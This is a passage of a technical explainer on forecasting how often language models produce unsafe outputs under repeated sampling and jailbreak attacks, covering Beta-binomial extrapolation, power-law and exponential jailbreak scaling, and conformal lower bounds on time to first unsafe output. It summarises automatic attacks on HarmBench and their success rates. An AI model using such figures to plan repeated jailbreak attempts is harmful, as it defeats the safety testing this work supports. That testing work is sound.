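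## Extrapolating to more samples across a set of prompts

Suppose a tester has drawn 100 outputs for each prompt in a set and wants to know what share of the prompts would produce an unsafe output within 1,000 samples. The unbiased estimate from stored outputs only works up to 100 samples. Extrapolating to 1,000 requires an assumption about how p varies among the prompts, because no single value of p gives the right curve.

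Take the earlier set in which half the prompts have p = 0.1 and half have p = 0.001. The average p is 5.05%.

| Samples per prompt | True risk for the set | One-prompt formula with the average p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 33% | 40% |
| 100 | 55% | 99.4% |
| 1,000 | 82% | over 99.99% |

The hazard of this set falls because nearly all the prompts with p = 0.1 fail within the first 50 draws. The formula with the average p instead gives a constant hazard of 5%.

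Choosing p to match the observed risk doesn't help either. A p of 0.79% gives the correct 55% at 100 samples but 99.96% at 1,000, where the true figure is 82%.

### The Beta model

Different prompts have different values of p. Feng and colleagues assume that these values follow a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1) for positive numbers a and b. The average p is a/(a + b). The number a controls how many prompts have p close to zero. If a is below 1, the density rises without limit as p approaches zero, so the set contains many prompts that almost never fail.

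The hazard gives a short way to derive the curve. A prompt produces j safe outputs in a row with probability (1 − p)^j. Multiplying the density by this probability and rescaling it gives the distribution of p among the prompts that are still safe after j draws. This is another Beta distribution, with b + j in place of b, and its average is the hazard at the next draw:

h(j + 1) = a / (a + b + j)

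The share of prompts still safe after N samples is the product of 1 − h over the first N draws. Once j is large, each factor is close to 1 − a/j, and the product falls as a power of N:

share still safe after N ≈ C × N^(−a)

The constant C depends on a and b. With a = 0.4, about 40% of the prompts that are safe after N samples are still safe after 10N, whatever N is. For a single prompt, the chance of no unsafe output falls exponentially with the number of samples, so if it is 40% after N samples, it is about 0.01% after 10N.

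To estimate a and b, the tester counts the unsafe outputs, c, among the n outputs for each prompt. Averaging the binomial probability of this count over the Beta distribution gives the beta-binomial formula:

probability of c = C(n, c) × B(c + a, n − c + b) / B(a, b)

Here B(a, b) is the integral of p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1) over p from 0 to 1. Software finds the a and b that maximize the joint probability of the counts for all the prompts. Fitting a Beta distribution directly to the values of c/n is simpler, but it treats noisy estimates as exact and fails if any prompt has no unsafe outputs, because it uses the logarithm of c/n. The beta-binomial fit correctly treats such prompts as evidence that p is small.

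### Forecasting from the observed risk

Feng and colleagues get their best forecasts by starting from the observed risk at n and taking only a from the fit. Dividing the formula for N samples by the formula for n samples removes C, which leaves:

risk at N = 1 − (1 − risk at n) × (n/N)^a

Suppose 60% of the prompts produced an unsafe output within 100 samples, and the fit gives a = 0.4. The forecast for 1,000 samples is 1 − 0.4 × 0.1^0.4, or 84%. Solving for N gives the number of samples needed to reach a target risk:

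N = n × ((1 − risk at n) / (1 − target))^(1/a)

For a target of 95%, this is 100 × 8^2.5, or about 18,100 samples. If all the prompts had the same p, 327 would be enough.

When a is small, the risk grows slowly, because more of the remaining prompts have a tiny p. If the risk at 100 samples is still 60% but a is 0.8, reaching 95% takes about 1,345 samples instead of 18,100. Feng and colleagues comment that a small a makes the risk grow rapidly and that a modest number of attempts may then reach a high target, but their own formula gives the opposite result.

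The number of samples needed to reach a high target risk is also very sensitive to errors in a. Feng and colleagues' variance formula gives a standard error of at least 0.036 for a set of 159 prompts when a is near 0.4, however many outputs the tester draws for each prompt. The 95% interval for a therefore runs from about 0.33 to 0.47. Across this interval, the forecast risk at 1,000 samples varies only from 81% to 86%, but the number of samples needed to reach a 95% risk varies from about 8,000 to 56,000.

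These ranges don't account for error in the 60% estimate. If the 159 prompts are a random sample from a larger population, that estimate has a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

### Why the mean time can be infinite

For one prompt, the mean of T is 1/p. For a set of prompts, the mean is the share with no unsafe output after N samples, summed over N = 0, 1, 2 and so on. If this share falls as N^(−a), the mean is infinite when a ≤ 1 and (a + b − 1)/(a − 1) when a > 1.

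A typical prompt can fail quickly even when the mean of T is infinite. In the worked example, half the prompts fail within about 60 samples, 90% within 3,200 and 99% within about a million. But the average of T would keep rising as more prompts were included, because a few very safe prompts would make up most of the total.

The mean can mislead even when it is finite. In one of the combinations that Feng and colleagues tested, the fit gave a = 1.01 and b = 0.77. The median of T is then 1, since more than half the prompts fail on the first attempt, while the mean is 78. Had the fit given a = 0.99, a difference well within the margin of error, the mean would have been infinite. (The Beta distribution also fitted the data poorly in that case.)

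If every prompt in a finite set has p above zero, the mean time is finite, but the prompts with the lowest p account for most of it. For example, if three prompts have p = 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, their mean times are 10, 100 and 1,000 samples, and the last prompt accounts for 90% of the total. Testers should therefore report quantiles, such as the number of samples by which 50%, 90% or 95% of the prompts have produced an unsafe output, and say which they observed and which they forecast.

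### A test on 159 requests

Feng and colleagues tested their method on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a safety benchmark. They used all twelve combinations of three automatic attacks, two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B), and two judges. The attacks changed the spelling of the request at random, added text written by a trained model, or reworded the request. Each attempt used a fresh version of the request and a fresh output, so p here is the chance that a new version and its output together give a success.

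For every request in each combination, the researchers made 10,000 attempts and used them to calculate the risk at 1,000. They then picked 100 of the outcomes at random, made a forecast from those alone and repeated this five times. They compared their method with a plug-in baseline, which puts each request's c/n into the one-prompt formula and averages the results. Four of the combinations show the pattern:

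| Attack, model and judge | True risk at 1,000 | Plug-in forecast | Beta forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added text, GPT-4.1-mini, HarmBench classifier | 75.2% | 63.4% | 74.3% |
| Spelling changes, GPT-4.1-mini, HarmBench classifier | 92.6% | 77.2% | 89.4% |
| Spelling changes, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-mini as judge | 88.6% | 67.0% | 82.5% |
| Rewording, Llama-3.1-8B, HarmBench classifier | 98.7% | 86.5% | 96.4% |

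Over all twelve, the mean absolute error was 1.66 percentage points for the Beta forecast and 12.04 for the baseline. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25 instead of 1.66, but the individual results average 1.66.)

The baseline is easy to beat. The plug-in formula gives a request with one success in 100 attempts a 99.996% chance of at least one success in 1,000, and gives a request with no successes a zero chance. The baseline forecast is therefore almost the same as the share of requests with at least one success in the first 100 attempts, and its error is roughly the rise in risk between 100 and 1,000 attempts.

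The Beta forecasts were too low in nine of the twelve combinations and too high in two. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this tendency. In a safety test, underestimating the risk is the dangerous error because it makes T look longer than it is. Errors in percentage points also look small when the risk is close to 100%. In the last row of the table, the forecast predicted that 3.6% of the requests would still be safe, nearly three times the true share of 1.3%.

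The experiments extrapolate by a factor of ten, far less than the worked example's forecast of 18,100 samples from 100. Feng and colleagues did check three forecasts of the number of attempts needed to reach 95%, using 200 attempts per request. The forecasts were 466, 382 and 197, and the true values were 484, 320 and 223. These are good results, but the largest true value is less than two and a half times the 200 attempts already made.

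On GPT-4.1-mini, the spelling attack had a lower success rate than the added-text attack on the first attempt but overtook it after about 15 attempts per request. With the HarmBench classifier as judge, the fitted value of a was 0.37 for the spelling attack and 0.16 for the added-text attack. The success rate therefore rose faster for the attack with the larger a, which also contradicts the comment that a small a means rapid growth.

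Adding prompts improves the estimate of *a* more reliably than adding draws per prompt. In a simulation with 10,000 outputs, Feng and colleagues got the most precise estimate from about 10 draws for each of 1,000 prompts. When they used only 40 of the 159 requests, the mean error rose from 1.7 to 2.9 points. The estimate applies only to the kind of prompts in the set, and a different benchmark, attack or judge would need a new fit.

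### Power law or exponential

When the share still safe falls as a fixed power of N, the curve is a power law. Hughes and colleagues first reported this pattern for jailbreaks in 2024, according to Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*

Schaeffer and colleagues found the power law puzzling because the chance of no success on any one prompt falls exponentially with the number of samples, and their data confirmed this for individual prompts. They proved that this chance, averaged over prompts, follows a power law with exponent a if the density of p near zero is proportional to p^(a−1). Under mild conditions, the converse also holds. Many distributions have this property, including the Beta distribution.

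Let p be the probability that a single sample for a given prompt is unsafe. After N samples, most prompts with p far above 1/N have produced an unsafe output, and most with p far below 1/N have not. The share of prompts still safe is therefore close to the share with p below about 1/N. If lowering this threshold tenfold always cuts the share by the same factor, the share falls as a power law in N. If every prompt has p above some minimum greater than zero, the share must eventually fall exponentially.

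Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, reported in March 2026 that strong attacks change the law. Without an attack, the share still safe fell roughly as a power of N. When they added a long adversarial text to each request, it fell much faster on several open-weight models, and they fitted a curve with an extra exponential factor:

share still safe after N ≈ C × N^(−v) × e^(−mN)

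Here v is the power-law exponent, and m equals −ln(1 − p_min), where p_min is the lowest unsafe probability in the population of prompts. If some prompts have unsafe probabilities arbitrarily close to zero, p_min and m are zero and only the power law remains. If an attack makes even the safest prompts sometimes produce unsafe outputs, m is positive and the exponential factor eventually dominates. For Llama-3.2-3B under attack, Halder and colleagues put the highest safe probability at about 0.9, so p_min is about 0.1. The exponential factor alone would reduce the share of prompts still safe by a factor of about 38,000 within 100 samples.

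They also derived both patterns from a simplified model of text generation. The model is borrowed from the physics of disordered magnets, and in it a stronger attack acts like a stronger magnetic field. Halder and colleagues repeated the claim in a June 2026 summary and added that weaker models are more likely than stronger ones to show the exponential pattern under attack.

### The hardest prompt in a finite set

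In September 2026, Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, replied that an exponential ending can come from the prompt set instead of the model. For a set of P prompts, the share still safe is an average of P exponential curves:

share still safe after N = ((1 − p_1)^N + (1 − p_2)^N + … + (1 − p_P)^N) / P

Suppose one prompt has a smaller p than all the others. Each other prompt's term divided by this prompt's term is a number below 1 raised to the power N, which shrinks to zero as N grows. This leaves (1 − p_min)^N / P, a pure exponential, where p_min is now the smallest p in the set.

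The set of three prompts with p = 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 shows the change. The last column extrapolates from the fall between 100 and 1,000 samples, assuming a power law.

| Samples per prompt | Share still safe | Power law through the values at 100 and 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 42% | 42% |
| 1,000 | 12% | 12% |
| 10,000 | 0.0015% | 3.5% |

By 1,000 samples, the other two prompts have almost certainly failed, so between 1,000 and 10,000 the curve follows the last prompt alone, even though the model has not changed. Adding a fourth prompt with p = 0.0001 would delay the steep fall until about ten times as many samples. If the set contained a prompt that could never fail, the curve would level off instead.

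As a rough rule, the hardest prompt starts to dominate when only about one prompt is expected to have produced no unsafe output yet. In the worked example with a = 0.4, this happens after about 3.2 million samples per prompt for a set of 159 prompts, and after about 580,000 for a set of 80.

Biroli tested the idea on two Qwen2.5 models with 400 harmful requests and 10,000 attempts per request. Each attempt added random noise to the model's internal representation of the request. Larger random subsets of the requests followed the predicted curve for longer before becoming exponential. If a minimum p shared by all requests had caused this change, it would have come at about the same point for any large subset.

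Judge errors had a large effect on when the curve turned exponential. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the turn came after about 100 attempts under the main judge. When the HarmBench classifier labelled the same outputs, the turn had not come by 10,000 attempts. Biroli read 97 outputs that only the main judge had flagged, sampled from the 20 hardest requests, and found that only 2 were harmful. False alarms alone can therefore make the curve end exponentially. If a judge wrongly flags safe outputs at a rate f on every prompt, the share of prompts with no flag after N attempts can be no larger than (1 − f)^N, even if the true curve is a power law.

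Biroli believes that the published crossover is an effect of the finite prompt set, but the experiment does not rule out Halder and colleagues' explanation. It used random noise instead of a fixed adversarial text, and a text that raises every prompt's p to 10% would produce a real exponential fall in a set of any size. The data from Halder and colleagues cannot settle the question either, because their code could not follow the share still safe below about 0.1%, and any finite set whose prompts can all fail has a smallest p. Adding prompts would distinguish the two explanations by showing whether the estimate of m stays the same or keeps falling.

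The finite-set effect may also explain why the curve for Llama 3 8B fell faster than any power of N, an exception to the 2024 power law. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that every prompt in that test had failed within the allowed attempts, so none had a tiny p.

### Whether the exponent stays fixed

Biroli also disputes that the power law holds before the hardest prompt accounts for most of the share still safe. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, no single prompt supplied more than half of that share at any point up to 5,000 attempts, so the finite-set effect was small in this range. With the HarmBench classifier as judge, the exponent still rose from 0.13 at 30 attempts to 0.37 at 300 and 0.65 at 3,000. Under a Beta distribution, the exponent also rises at first, but then levels off at the distribution's parameter a.

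Biroli instead uses a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of p follows a bell curve. It has fewer prompts with extremely small p than a Beta distribution, and its exponent keeps rising slowly. Biroli fitted both distributions to results for up to 100 altered versions of each request, then forecast the share still safe for up to 10,000. For the 7-billion-parameter model, again with the HarmBench classifier, the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.07 with the log-normal and 1.7 with the Beta.

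A rising exponent would explain why the Beta forecasts of Feng and colleagues were usually too low. If the exponent a is larger at 1,000 samples than at 100, more prompts fail between those two points than a fixed a predicts. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar bias when it compared forecasts with results from 10,000 attempts per problem in programming, mathematics and harmful requests. An earlier method that fits a distribution to p consistently underestimated the success rate for large numbers of attempts. Fitting a straight line to the curve on logarithmic axes was worse and often forecast success rates above 100%.

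Biroli's comparison fitted the log-normal to 300 outputs from each of the 100 versions, or 30,000 per request, so it doesn't show how well the method would work with only 100 outputs. It also covered only open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and most of the experiments used noise that an outside user of a commercial model could not add.

### Why the data cannot settle the distribution near zero

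With n draws per prompt, the tester sees only how many prompts gave each number of unsafe outputs from 0 to n. If p is a prompt's probability of an unsafe output on one draw, the expected share of prompts with c unsafe outputs is the average of C(n, c) × p^c × (1 − p)^(n−c) over the prompts, which expands into powers of p up to p^n. Even with unlimited prompts, the counts therefore determine only the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^n. The risk over a larger number of draws N also depends on the averages of higher powers, and two distributions of p can agree on the first n averages but differ on the rest.

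Suppose a fifth of the 159 prompts have a p of 1 in a million. A test with 100 samples per prompt gives about 3,200 outputs for these prompts, and the chance that even one is unsafe is about 0.3%. The results would almost certainly be the same if these prompts could never fail. But after a million samples each, about 63% of them would have produced an unsafe output.

Feng and colleagues describe how to extend the Beta model to include a group of prompts that never fail. The risk then levels off below 100%. If 10% of the prompts in the worked example never failed, the risk would never exceed 90%, and the forecast of 95% after 18,100 samples would be wrong however precisely the tester had estimated a.

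This unseen part of the distribution also determines whether the mean of T is infinite. Feng and colleagues fitted twelve combinations, and the value of a was below 1 in ten of them, which implies an infinite mean. A log-normal distribution always has a finite mean. When Biroli counted an output as unsafe only if both judges flagged it, the fit for the 7-billion-parameter model implied a mean T of about 850 attempts for the middle request and about 10,600 for the whole population.

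A tester can check a forecast by holding back data. For example, the tester can fit the exponent a to 10 draws per prompt, then compare the forecast for 100 draws with the risk observed at 100. This would show if the exponent is already rising, but it would not reveal the fifth of the prompts with a p of 1 in a million. The tester could find those only by drawing far more outputs for the prompts that have not yet produced an unsafe one, or by estimating their p with importance sampling.

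## Predicting a lower bound for a prompt not yet tested

To estimate T for one prompt, a tester needs outputs from that prompt. A curve fitted to a set of prompts describes the set as a whole, not each member. Neither helps a company that receives a new prompt and has to answer within seconds. Davidov and colleagues, who published their method at the AISTATS conference in May 2026, use the text of the prompt to calculate a lower predictive bound, L, without drawing any outputs for it. For a target of 90%, the bound should satisfy:

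P(T ≥ L(X)) ≥ 90%

Here X is a new prompt picked at random from some population. The coverage is the share of new prompts whose T is at least the bound.

A bound of 50 means that the first 49 outputs should be safe, since T ≥ 50 allows the fiftieth to be unsafe. Valid bounds are easy to produce, because T is never less than 1 and a bound of 1 therefore always holds. It is harder to make the bounds high enough to be useful while keeping the coverage at 90%.

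### From a prompt to a predicted quantile

If the tester knew how T varies for a prompt, the best bound would be the 10% quantile of T, which is the largest number that T falls below at most 10% of the time. For independent draws with unsafe probability p, the quantile at any level τ is:

quantile at level τ = ln(1 − τ) / ln(1 − p), rounded up

With p = 1 in 1,000, the 5% quantile is 52 samples, the 10% quantile is 106 and the 20% quantile is 224. A higher quantile gives a larger lower bound, but that bound fails more often.

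Nobody knows p for a new prompt, so a model has to predict it. Davidov and colleagues drew 500 outputs for each training prompt and had a judge label them. They trained ModernBERT-base, a neural network that takes text as input, to predict the share of unsafe outputs. The formula above converts the predicted p into a quantile at any level the tester chooses.

These predictions can be badly wrong. A prompt with p = 1 in 1,000 has a 61% chance of producing only safe outputs in 500 samples. If it does, it enters the training data with an unsafe share of zero, just like a prompt with p = 1 in a billion. The network can distinguish the two prompts only if one of them resembles prompts that did produce unsafe outputs.

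Davidov and colleagues therefore hold back a calibration set of other prompts and use it to adjust the level. If the model's 10% quantiles fail for 20% of the calibration prompts, the tester moves to a lower level, perhaps 4%, and uses it for every new prompt. Calibration changes only the level, so if the model ranks a risky prompt as safer than a harmless one, the ranking stays wrong, although the coverage over all prompts can still be right.

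### What survival analysis contributes

To adjust the level, the tester has to know how often T falls below the predicted quantile. This is easy with an unlimited budget, because the tester can sample from every calibration prompt until an unsafe output appears. With a limited budget, some tests are censored before they reach the predicted quantile, so the tester can't tell whether T falls below it for those prompts.

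Candès, Lei and Ren (2021), in *Conformalized Survival Analysis*, solved a version of this problem for patients. They wanted a lower bound on each patient's survival time that would hold at a stated rate with any prediction model, and they tested their method on COVID-19 data from the UK Biobank. The simplest approach treats the end of observation as a death. The recorded time then never exceeds the true survival time, so a valid lower bound on the recorded time is also a valid lower bound on the survival time.

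But the resulting bounds can be far shorter than necessary. In an example from Candès and colleagues, survival times and observation times are independent and exponentially distributed. If the average observation time is a ninth of the average survival time, the bound is only a tenth as long as it could be. They also proved that no method can do better without further knowledge, because any bound that is valid for every distribution satisfying the usual condition on censoring must also be valid for the survival times as cut off by the end of observation.

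The method also relies on knowing the chance that the study observes a given kind of patient for at least a chosen length of time. It discards every patient observed for less time and weights the others by the inverse of their chance of being kept. If a study keeps one in four patients from some hospital, each patient kept counts as four.

A single cutoff works poorly when observation times differ a lot between groups. A high cutoff discards nearly everyone in some groups, and a low one gives short bounds for all. In *Conformalized survival analysis with adaptive cutoffs*, Gui, Hore and colleagues (2022) let the cutoff vary by patient. They also turned calibration into a search over quantile levels, an approach Davidov and colleagues adopted.

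Medical researchers usually have to estimate the probabilities used to compute the weights. Both papers show that the coverage is approximately right if either these probabilities or the predicted quantiles are accurate. A tester of language models knows the probabilities exactly, because the tester decides how many outputs to draw for each prompt. The quality of the prediction model then affects only how large the bounds are.

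Random limits can support higher bounds with the same sampling budget. With an average budget of 200 outputs per prompt, a tester could draw up to 200 outputs for every calibration prompt, but would learn nothing about what happens after the 200th. The tester could instead pick one prompt in ten at random and draw up to 2,000 outputs for each. Each tested prompt then represents ten, which makes the estimate noisier, but the estimate can support bounds of up to 2,000.

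### Calibration step by step

The procedure has five steps:

1. For each calibration prompt, take the model's quantile at a fairly high level, such as 20% or 30%, as the planned count. Replace any planned count above a maximum, M, with M.
2. Decide at random whether to test the prompt, using a probability π set in advance. If the answer is yes, draw outputs until the first unsafe one or until the planned count. If it is no, draw nothing.
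3. Give each tested prompt a weight of 1/π.
4. For each level up to the one used for planning, add up the weights of the tested prompts whose T fell below the predicted quantile at that level. Divide by the number of all calibration prompts, including the untested ones. This is the estimated miss rate.
5. Choose the largest level at which the estimated miss rate is no higher than the target, provided that the same is true of every lower level.

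The estimate is unbiased because each prompt is weighted by 1/π, which offsets its chance of being included. A prompt with π = 1/3 is included in a third of all possible tests and counts three times in each of those.

In an invented example, a tester wants 80% coverage and has 18 calibration prompts. The model's 30% quantile is 100 for six of them, 400 for another six and 900 for the last six. The tester uses these quantiles as the planned counts and tests prompts in the three groups with probabilities 1, 1/2 and 1/3, respectively. The tester randomly selects all six prompts in the first group, three in the second and two in the third.

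Four of the 11 tested prompts produce an unsafe output. Two with a planned count of 100 fail at draws 40 and 80, one with a planned count of 400 fails at draw 150, and one with a planned count of 900 fails at draw 500.

| Level | Predicted quantiles for the three groups | Failures below the quantile | Sum of weights | Estimated miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30, 119, 266 | None | 0 | 0% |
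| 15% | 46, 183, 411 | Draws 40 and 150 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 17% |
| 20% | 63, 251, 564 | Draws 40, 150 and 500 | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 | 33% |
| 30% | 100, 400, 900 | All four | 1 + 1 + 2 + 3 = 7 | 39% |

Without calibration, the tester would use the model's 20% quantiles, which seem to miss about 33% of the time. Of the four levels in the table, 15% is the largest with an estimated miss rate below 20%. The full method also checks the levels in between and selects about 18%, just below the level at which the failure at draw 500 would count as a miss. New prompts like those in the three groups would get bounds of 56, 223 and 500.

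The level used for planning limits the search, because the tester has no data beyond the planned counts. A high planning level leaves room to correct a model that is too cautious, but it wastes outputs. In the example, if the final level had been 10%, only the first 30 of every 100 planned draws would have mattered. Davidov and colleagues planned with the 56% quantile in their experiments. For a final level of 10%, only about 13 of every 100 planned draws would then matter, apart from prompts affected by the maximum M.

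### Why the limits cannot depend on the outputs

As in other uses of survival analysis, the limit on draws may depend on the prompt and the model's prediction for it, but not on the outputs. Sampling can still stop at the first unsafe output, because T is then known.

Suppose 100 calibration prompts all have a planned count of 100, and 20 of them would produce an unsafe output before draw 100. If the tester can test only half of the prompts and picks those 50 at random, about 10 of the 20 will be among them. Giving each of these a weight of 2 produces the correct miss rate of about 20%.

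Suppose the tester first draws five outputs for every prompt, all of them safe, and continues only with the 50 prompts whose outputs the judge scored as riskiest. If those include 16 of the 20, the estimated miss rate is 32%, and the final bounds will be shorter than necessary. A commercial service might instead suspend accounts after borderline outputs, cutting short the tests of the riskiest prompts. If the 50 tests that finish include only 4 of the 20, the estimate is 8%, and the bounds will be too long.

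This rules out using some of the efficient schemes for finding failures, such as Neyman allocation, on the calibration prompts. A tester can still use them on the training prompts, since the training step doesn't need to be unbiased.

### Dividing the sampling budget

The tester still has to choose the testing probabilities. If prompt i has planned count f_i and probability π_i, testing it requires at most f_i × π_i outputs on average, and the sum of these products over all n calibration prompts must not exceed the budget B. The actual number of outputs varies with the random choices and is lower when unsafe outputs end tests early.

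Davidov and colleagues choose the probabilities that make the estimated miss rate least noisy. If every prompt has the same chance, c, of falling below its predicted quantile, the variance of the estimate is:

variance = c × (mean weight − c) / n

The best probabilities are therefore those that minimize the mean of 1/π_i within the budget. Raising π_i slightly lowers 1/π_i at a rate of 1/π_i² and costs f_i outputs for each unit of probability. The gain per output is 1/(f_i × π_i²). If this were larger for one prompt than for another, the tester could improve the estimate by moving outputs from the second to the first. At the optimum, the gain per output must be equal for all prompts with π below 1, so π_i² is proportional to 1/f_i:

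π_i = c' / √f_i, or 1 if that is smaller

Software finds the constant c', the value that uses up the budget, by repeatedly halving an interval. Prompts with larger planned counts are less likely to be tested, but they still receive more outputs on average.

The table compares three ways of dividing 600 outputs among prompts with planned counts of 100, 400 and 900. The first draws a random limit for each prompt from a geometric distribution with a mean of 200, whatever its planned count. The second, which Davidov and colleagues call Basic, allots 200 outputs to each prompt, so π is 200 divided by the planned count, capped at 1. The third is the square-root rule.

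| Planned count | Geometric limits: chance (weight) | Equal shares: chance (weight) | Square-root rule: chance (weight) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 61% (1.6) | 1 (1) | 1 (1) |
| 400 | 14% (7.4) | 1/2 (2) | 1/2 (2) |
| 900 | 1.1% (91) | 2/9 (4.5) | 1/3 (3) |
| Mean weight | 33 | 2.5 | 2 |

Geometric limits do badly because a limit with a mean of 200 samples rarely reaches 900. When one does, the estimate counts that prompt as 91 prompts. Otherwise, the estimate contains no information about prompts that need that many samples.

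In this example, the square-root rule beats equal shares mostly because it spends the whole budget. The prompt with a planned count of 100 can't use its full share of 200, so equal shares use only 500 outputs on average. Splitting the other 100 equally between the two prompts with larger planned counts would lower the mean weight from 2.5 to 2.07, close to the optimum of 2. The square-root rule matters more when planned counts differ widely. With two prompts, planned counts of 100 and 10,000 and a budget of 200, equal shares give a mean weight of 50.5 and the square-root rule gives 30.25.

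### The coverage guarantee

The calibration prompts are a random sample, and an unlucky sample can lead to a level that is too high. The guarantee therefore has two percentages. With a confidence of 1 − δ over the calibration data, the coverage for new prompts is at least the target minus a slack:

slack = √((2γ² + 5) × ln(1/δ) / n)

γ is the largest weight any calibration prompt can have. If no planned count exceeds M, then γ is at most the larger of 1 and n × M/B. For a given γ, the longest bound a tester can get is γ times the average budget per calibration prompt.

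The next table uses 19,900 calibration prompts, a target of 90%, a confidence of 90% and an average budget of 200 outputs per prompt.

| Maximum weight γ | Longest possible bound | Slack | Guaranteed coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 2.8 points | 87.2% |
| 2 | 400 | 3.9 points | 86.1% |
| 10 | 2,000 | 15.4 points | 74.6% |
| 100 | 20,000 | Over 100 points | None |

To guarantee 90% coverage, a tester has to set a higher target. A target of 94% is enough when the maximum weight is 2, but no target is high enough when it is 10, because 90% plus the slack exceeds 100%. Reducing the slack to one percentage point would take about 160,000 calibration prompts at a maximum weight of 1 and 4.7 million at 10. The 18 prompts in the worked example are far too few for any guarantee.

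The formula is looser than it needs to be. Applying Hoeffding's inequality first to the outcomes for fixed prompts and then to the choice of prompts gives a tighter slack of √((γ² + 1) × ln(1/δ) / (2n)), which is 1.1 points when the maximum weight is 1 and 7.6 points when it is 10. The usual error is smaller still. With 19,900 prompts, a miss rate of 10% and a mean weight of 2, the variance formula gives a standard error of 0.3 points.

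The guarantee holds for any language model and any prediction model, however inaccurate. It also doesn't require the outputs for one prompt to be independent, as long as the system produces them in the same way during calibration and in use. If a chatbot's later replies depend on its earlier ones, the tester has to calibrate on sequences of such replies.

The maximum M loosens the bound most for very safe prompts. With p = 1 in a million, the ideal 90% bound is about 105,000 outputs, but if M is 2,400, the method can't give a bound above 2,400. Every prompt with a predicted p below about 1 in 23,000 gets that same 90% bound. To tell very safe prompts apart, a tester has to raise the budget or accept larger weights.

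### An average over prompts

Coverage of 90% is an average over all new prompts, so coverage can be much lower for some groups of prompts. Suppose 80% of prompts have short bounds that hold 95% of the time, and the other 20% have long bounds that hold only 70% of the time. Average coverage is still 90%, but if a company drops its safety checks only for prompts with long bounds, the bound would fail for 30% of those prompts.

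Long bounds are the most likely to be too long. Some prompts have a long bound because they are safe, and others because the model underestimated their risk. Selecting the prompts with the longest bounds therefore favors those whose risk was underestimated. Davidov and colleagues warn that the stated coverage doesn't hold for prompts grouped by their bounds, and they plan to address this with methods by Sesia and Svetnik and by Jin and Ren.

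Gui and colleagues proved that when the predicted quantiles are accurate, coverage is approximately right for each kind of case, not only on average. But good average coverage on a test set doesn't show that the quantiles are accurate. For example, a method that gave 90% of prompts a bound of 1 and the rest a bound of a million would have coverage of at least 90%.

A tester who knows in advance which group matters can calibrate on that group alone, such as all medical prompts or all prompts for which the uncalibrated model predicts a p below some threshold. The guarantee then applies within the group, but calibration uses fewer prompts. With a tenth of the 19,900 prompts, the slack at a maximum weight of 1 rises from 2.8 points to 9.

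### A test on 100,000 invented cases

Davidov and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data, where they could calculate the coverage exactly because they had chosen every p. They created 100,000 cases, each with a value of p and ten numbers that stood in for the prompt's text. In 90% of the cases, p was between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. In the other 10%, it was between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000. They used 45% of the cases for training, 45% for calibration and 10% for testing.

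The researchers deliberately made the prediction task hard. With 500 outputs for each training case, about 85% of the cases would have had no unsafe output. The researchers set the maximum weight at 10, aimed for 90% coverage and repeated the random parts of the calibration 20 times. The average budget ranged from 10 to 1,200 outputs per calibration case.

| Method | Coverage (target 90%) | Length of the bounds |
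|---|---|---|
| Model's 10% quantile, no calibration | Below the target | Too long for the target |
| Geometric limits | Far below the target at small budgets, above it at larger ones | Unstable |
| Equal shares, no maximum M | Close to the target at medium and large budgets, but varying a lot between runs | Longer than with a maximum |
| Equal shares with a maximum M | Close to the target | Stable, and longer as the budget grows |
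| Square-root rule with a maximum M | Close to the target, with the least variation | Stable, and longer as the budget grows |

At the smallest budget of 10 outputs per case, a maximum weight of 10 limits every bound to at most 100, but the ideal bound is at least 106 for every case in the data. Even if every case received a bound of 100, coverage would be about 97%, so it can be close to 90% only at larger budgets.

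Davidov and colleagues also report that the square-root rule's bounds became about as long as a perfect predictor's as the budget grew. On these data, a perfect predictor's bounds would average about 4,500 outputs. The safest tenth of the cases accounts for over 90% of that average, which is therefore a poor guide to the typical case, whose ideal bound is a few hundred outputs. With the largest budget, the maximum of 12,000 would reduce even the perfect predictor's average to about 1,600.

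In another comparison, they fixed the budget at 1,000 outputs per case and varied the maximum weight. Larger weights gave longer bounds and more variable coverage. Coverage varied about as much under the square-root rule with a maximum weight of 100 as under equal shares with a maximum weight of 10, but the square-root rule gave much longer bounds. With a maximum weight of 100 and 45,000 calibration cases, the formal guarantee is empty because the slack exceeds 100 percentage points. The method can evidently work well even when its guarantee is empty, but a tester would have to confirm this on separate test prompts.

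### A test on 99,442 real prompts

The second test used RealToxicityPrompts, a set of 99,442 sentences compiled to measure toxic language. Davidov and colleagues gave the first half of each sentence to Llama 3.2 1B, a small open-weight model, and had it write the rest. They counted an output as unsafe if the Detoxify classifier scored it above 0.5. They used half the prompts for training, 10% for validation, 20% for calibration and 20% for the final test.

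The experiment used about 30 million outputs. Nearly 25 million of them were for training, with 500 for each of 49,721 prompts. The training budget is separate from the calibration budget, so a tester who plans only for calibration will underestimate how many outputs are needed. Calibration took about 4 minutes on six graphics processors with an average budget of 10 outputs per prompt, and 1.8 hours on four processors with an average budget of 1,200. Each new prompt then needs only one run of the prediction network.

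This time the researchers set the maximum weight at 2, so no bound could exceed twice the average budget. They checked each test prompt by drawing as many outputs as its bound required, up to 2,400. The uncalibrated and geometric methods sometimes gave bounds above 2,400, so the researchers could only determine a range for those two methods' coverage.

Here, the uncalibrated model had coverage above 90% and bounds that were shorter than necessary. This was the opposite of its error on the artificial data. Geometric limits gave invalid bounds at small budgets, with large differences between the five runs. The square-root rule's coverage stayed close to 90% at every budget and varied little. Its bounds lengthened as the budget grew, exceeding those of the uncalibrated model and approaching those from geometric limits.

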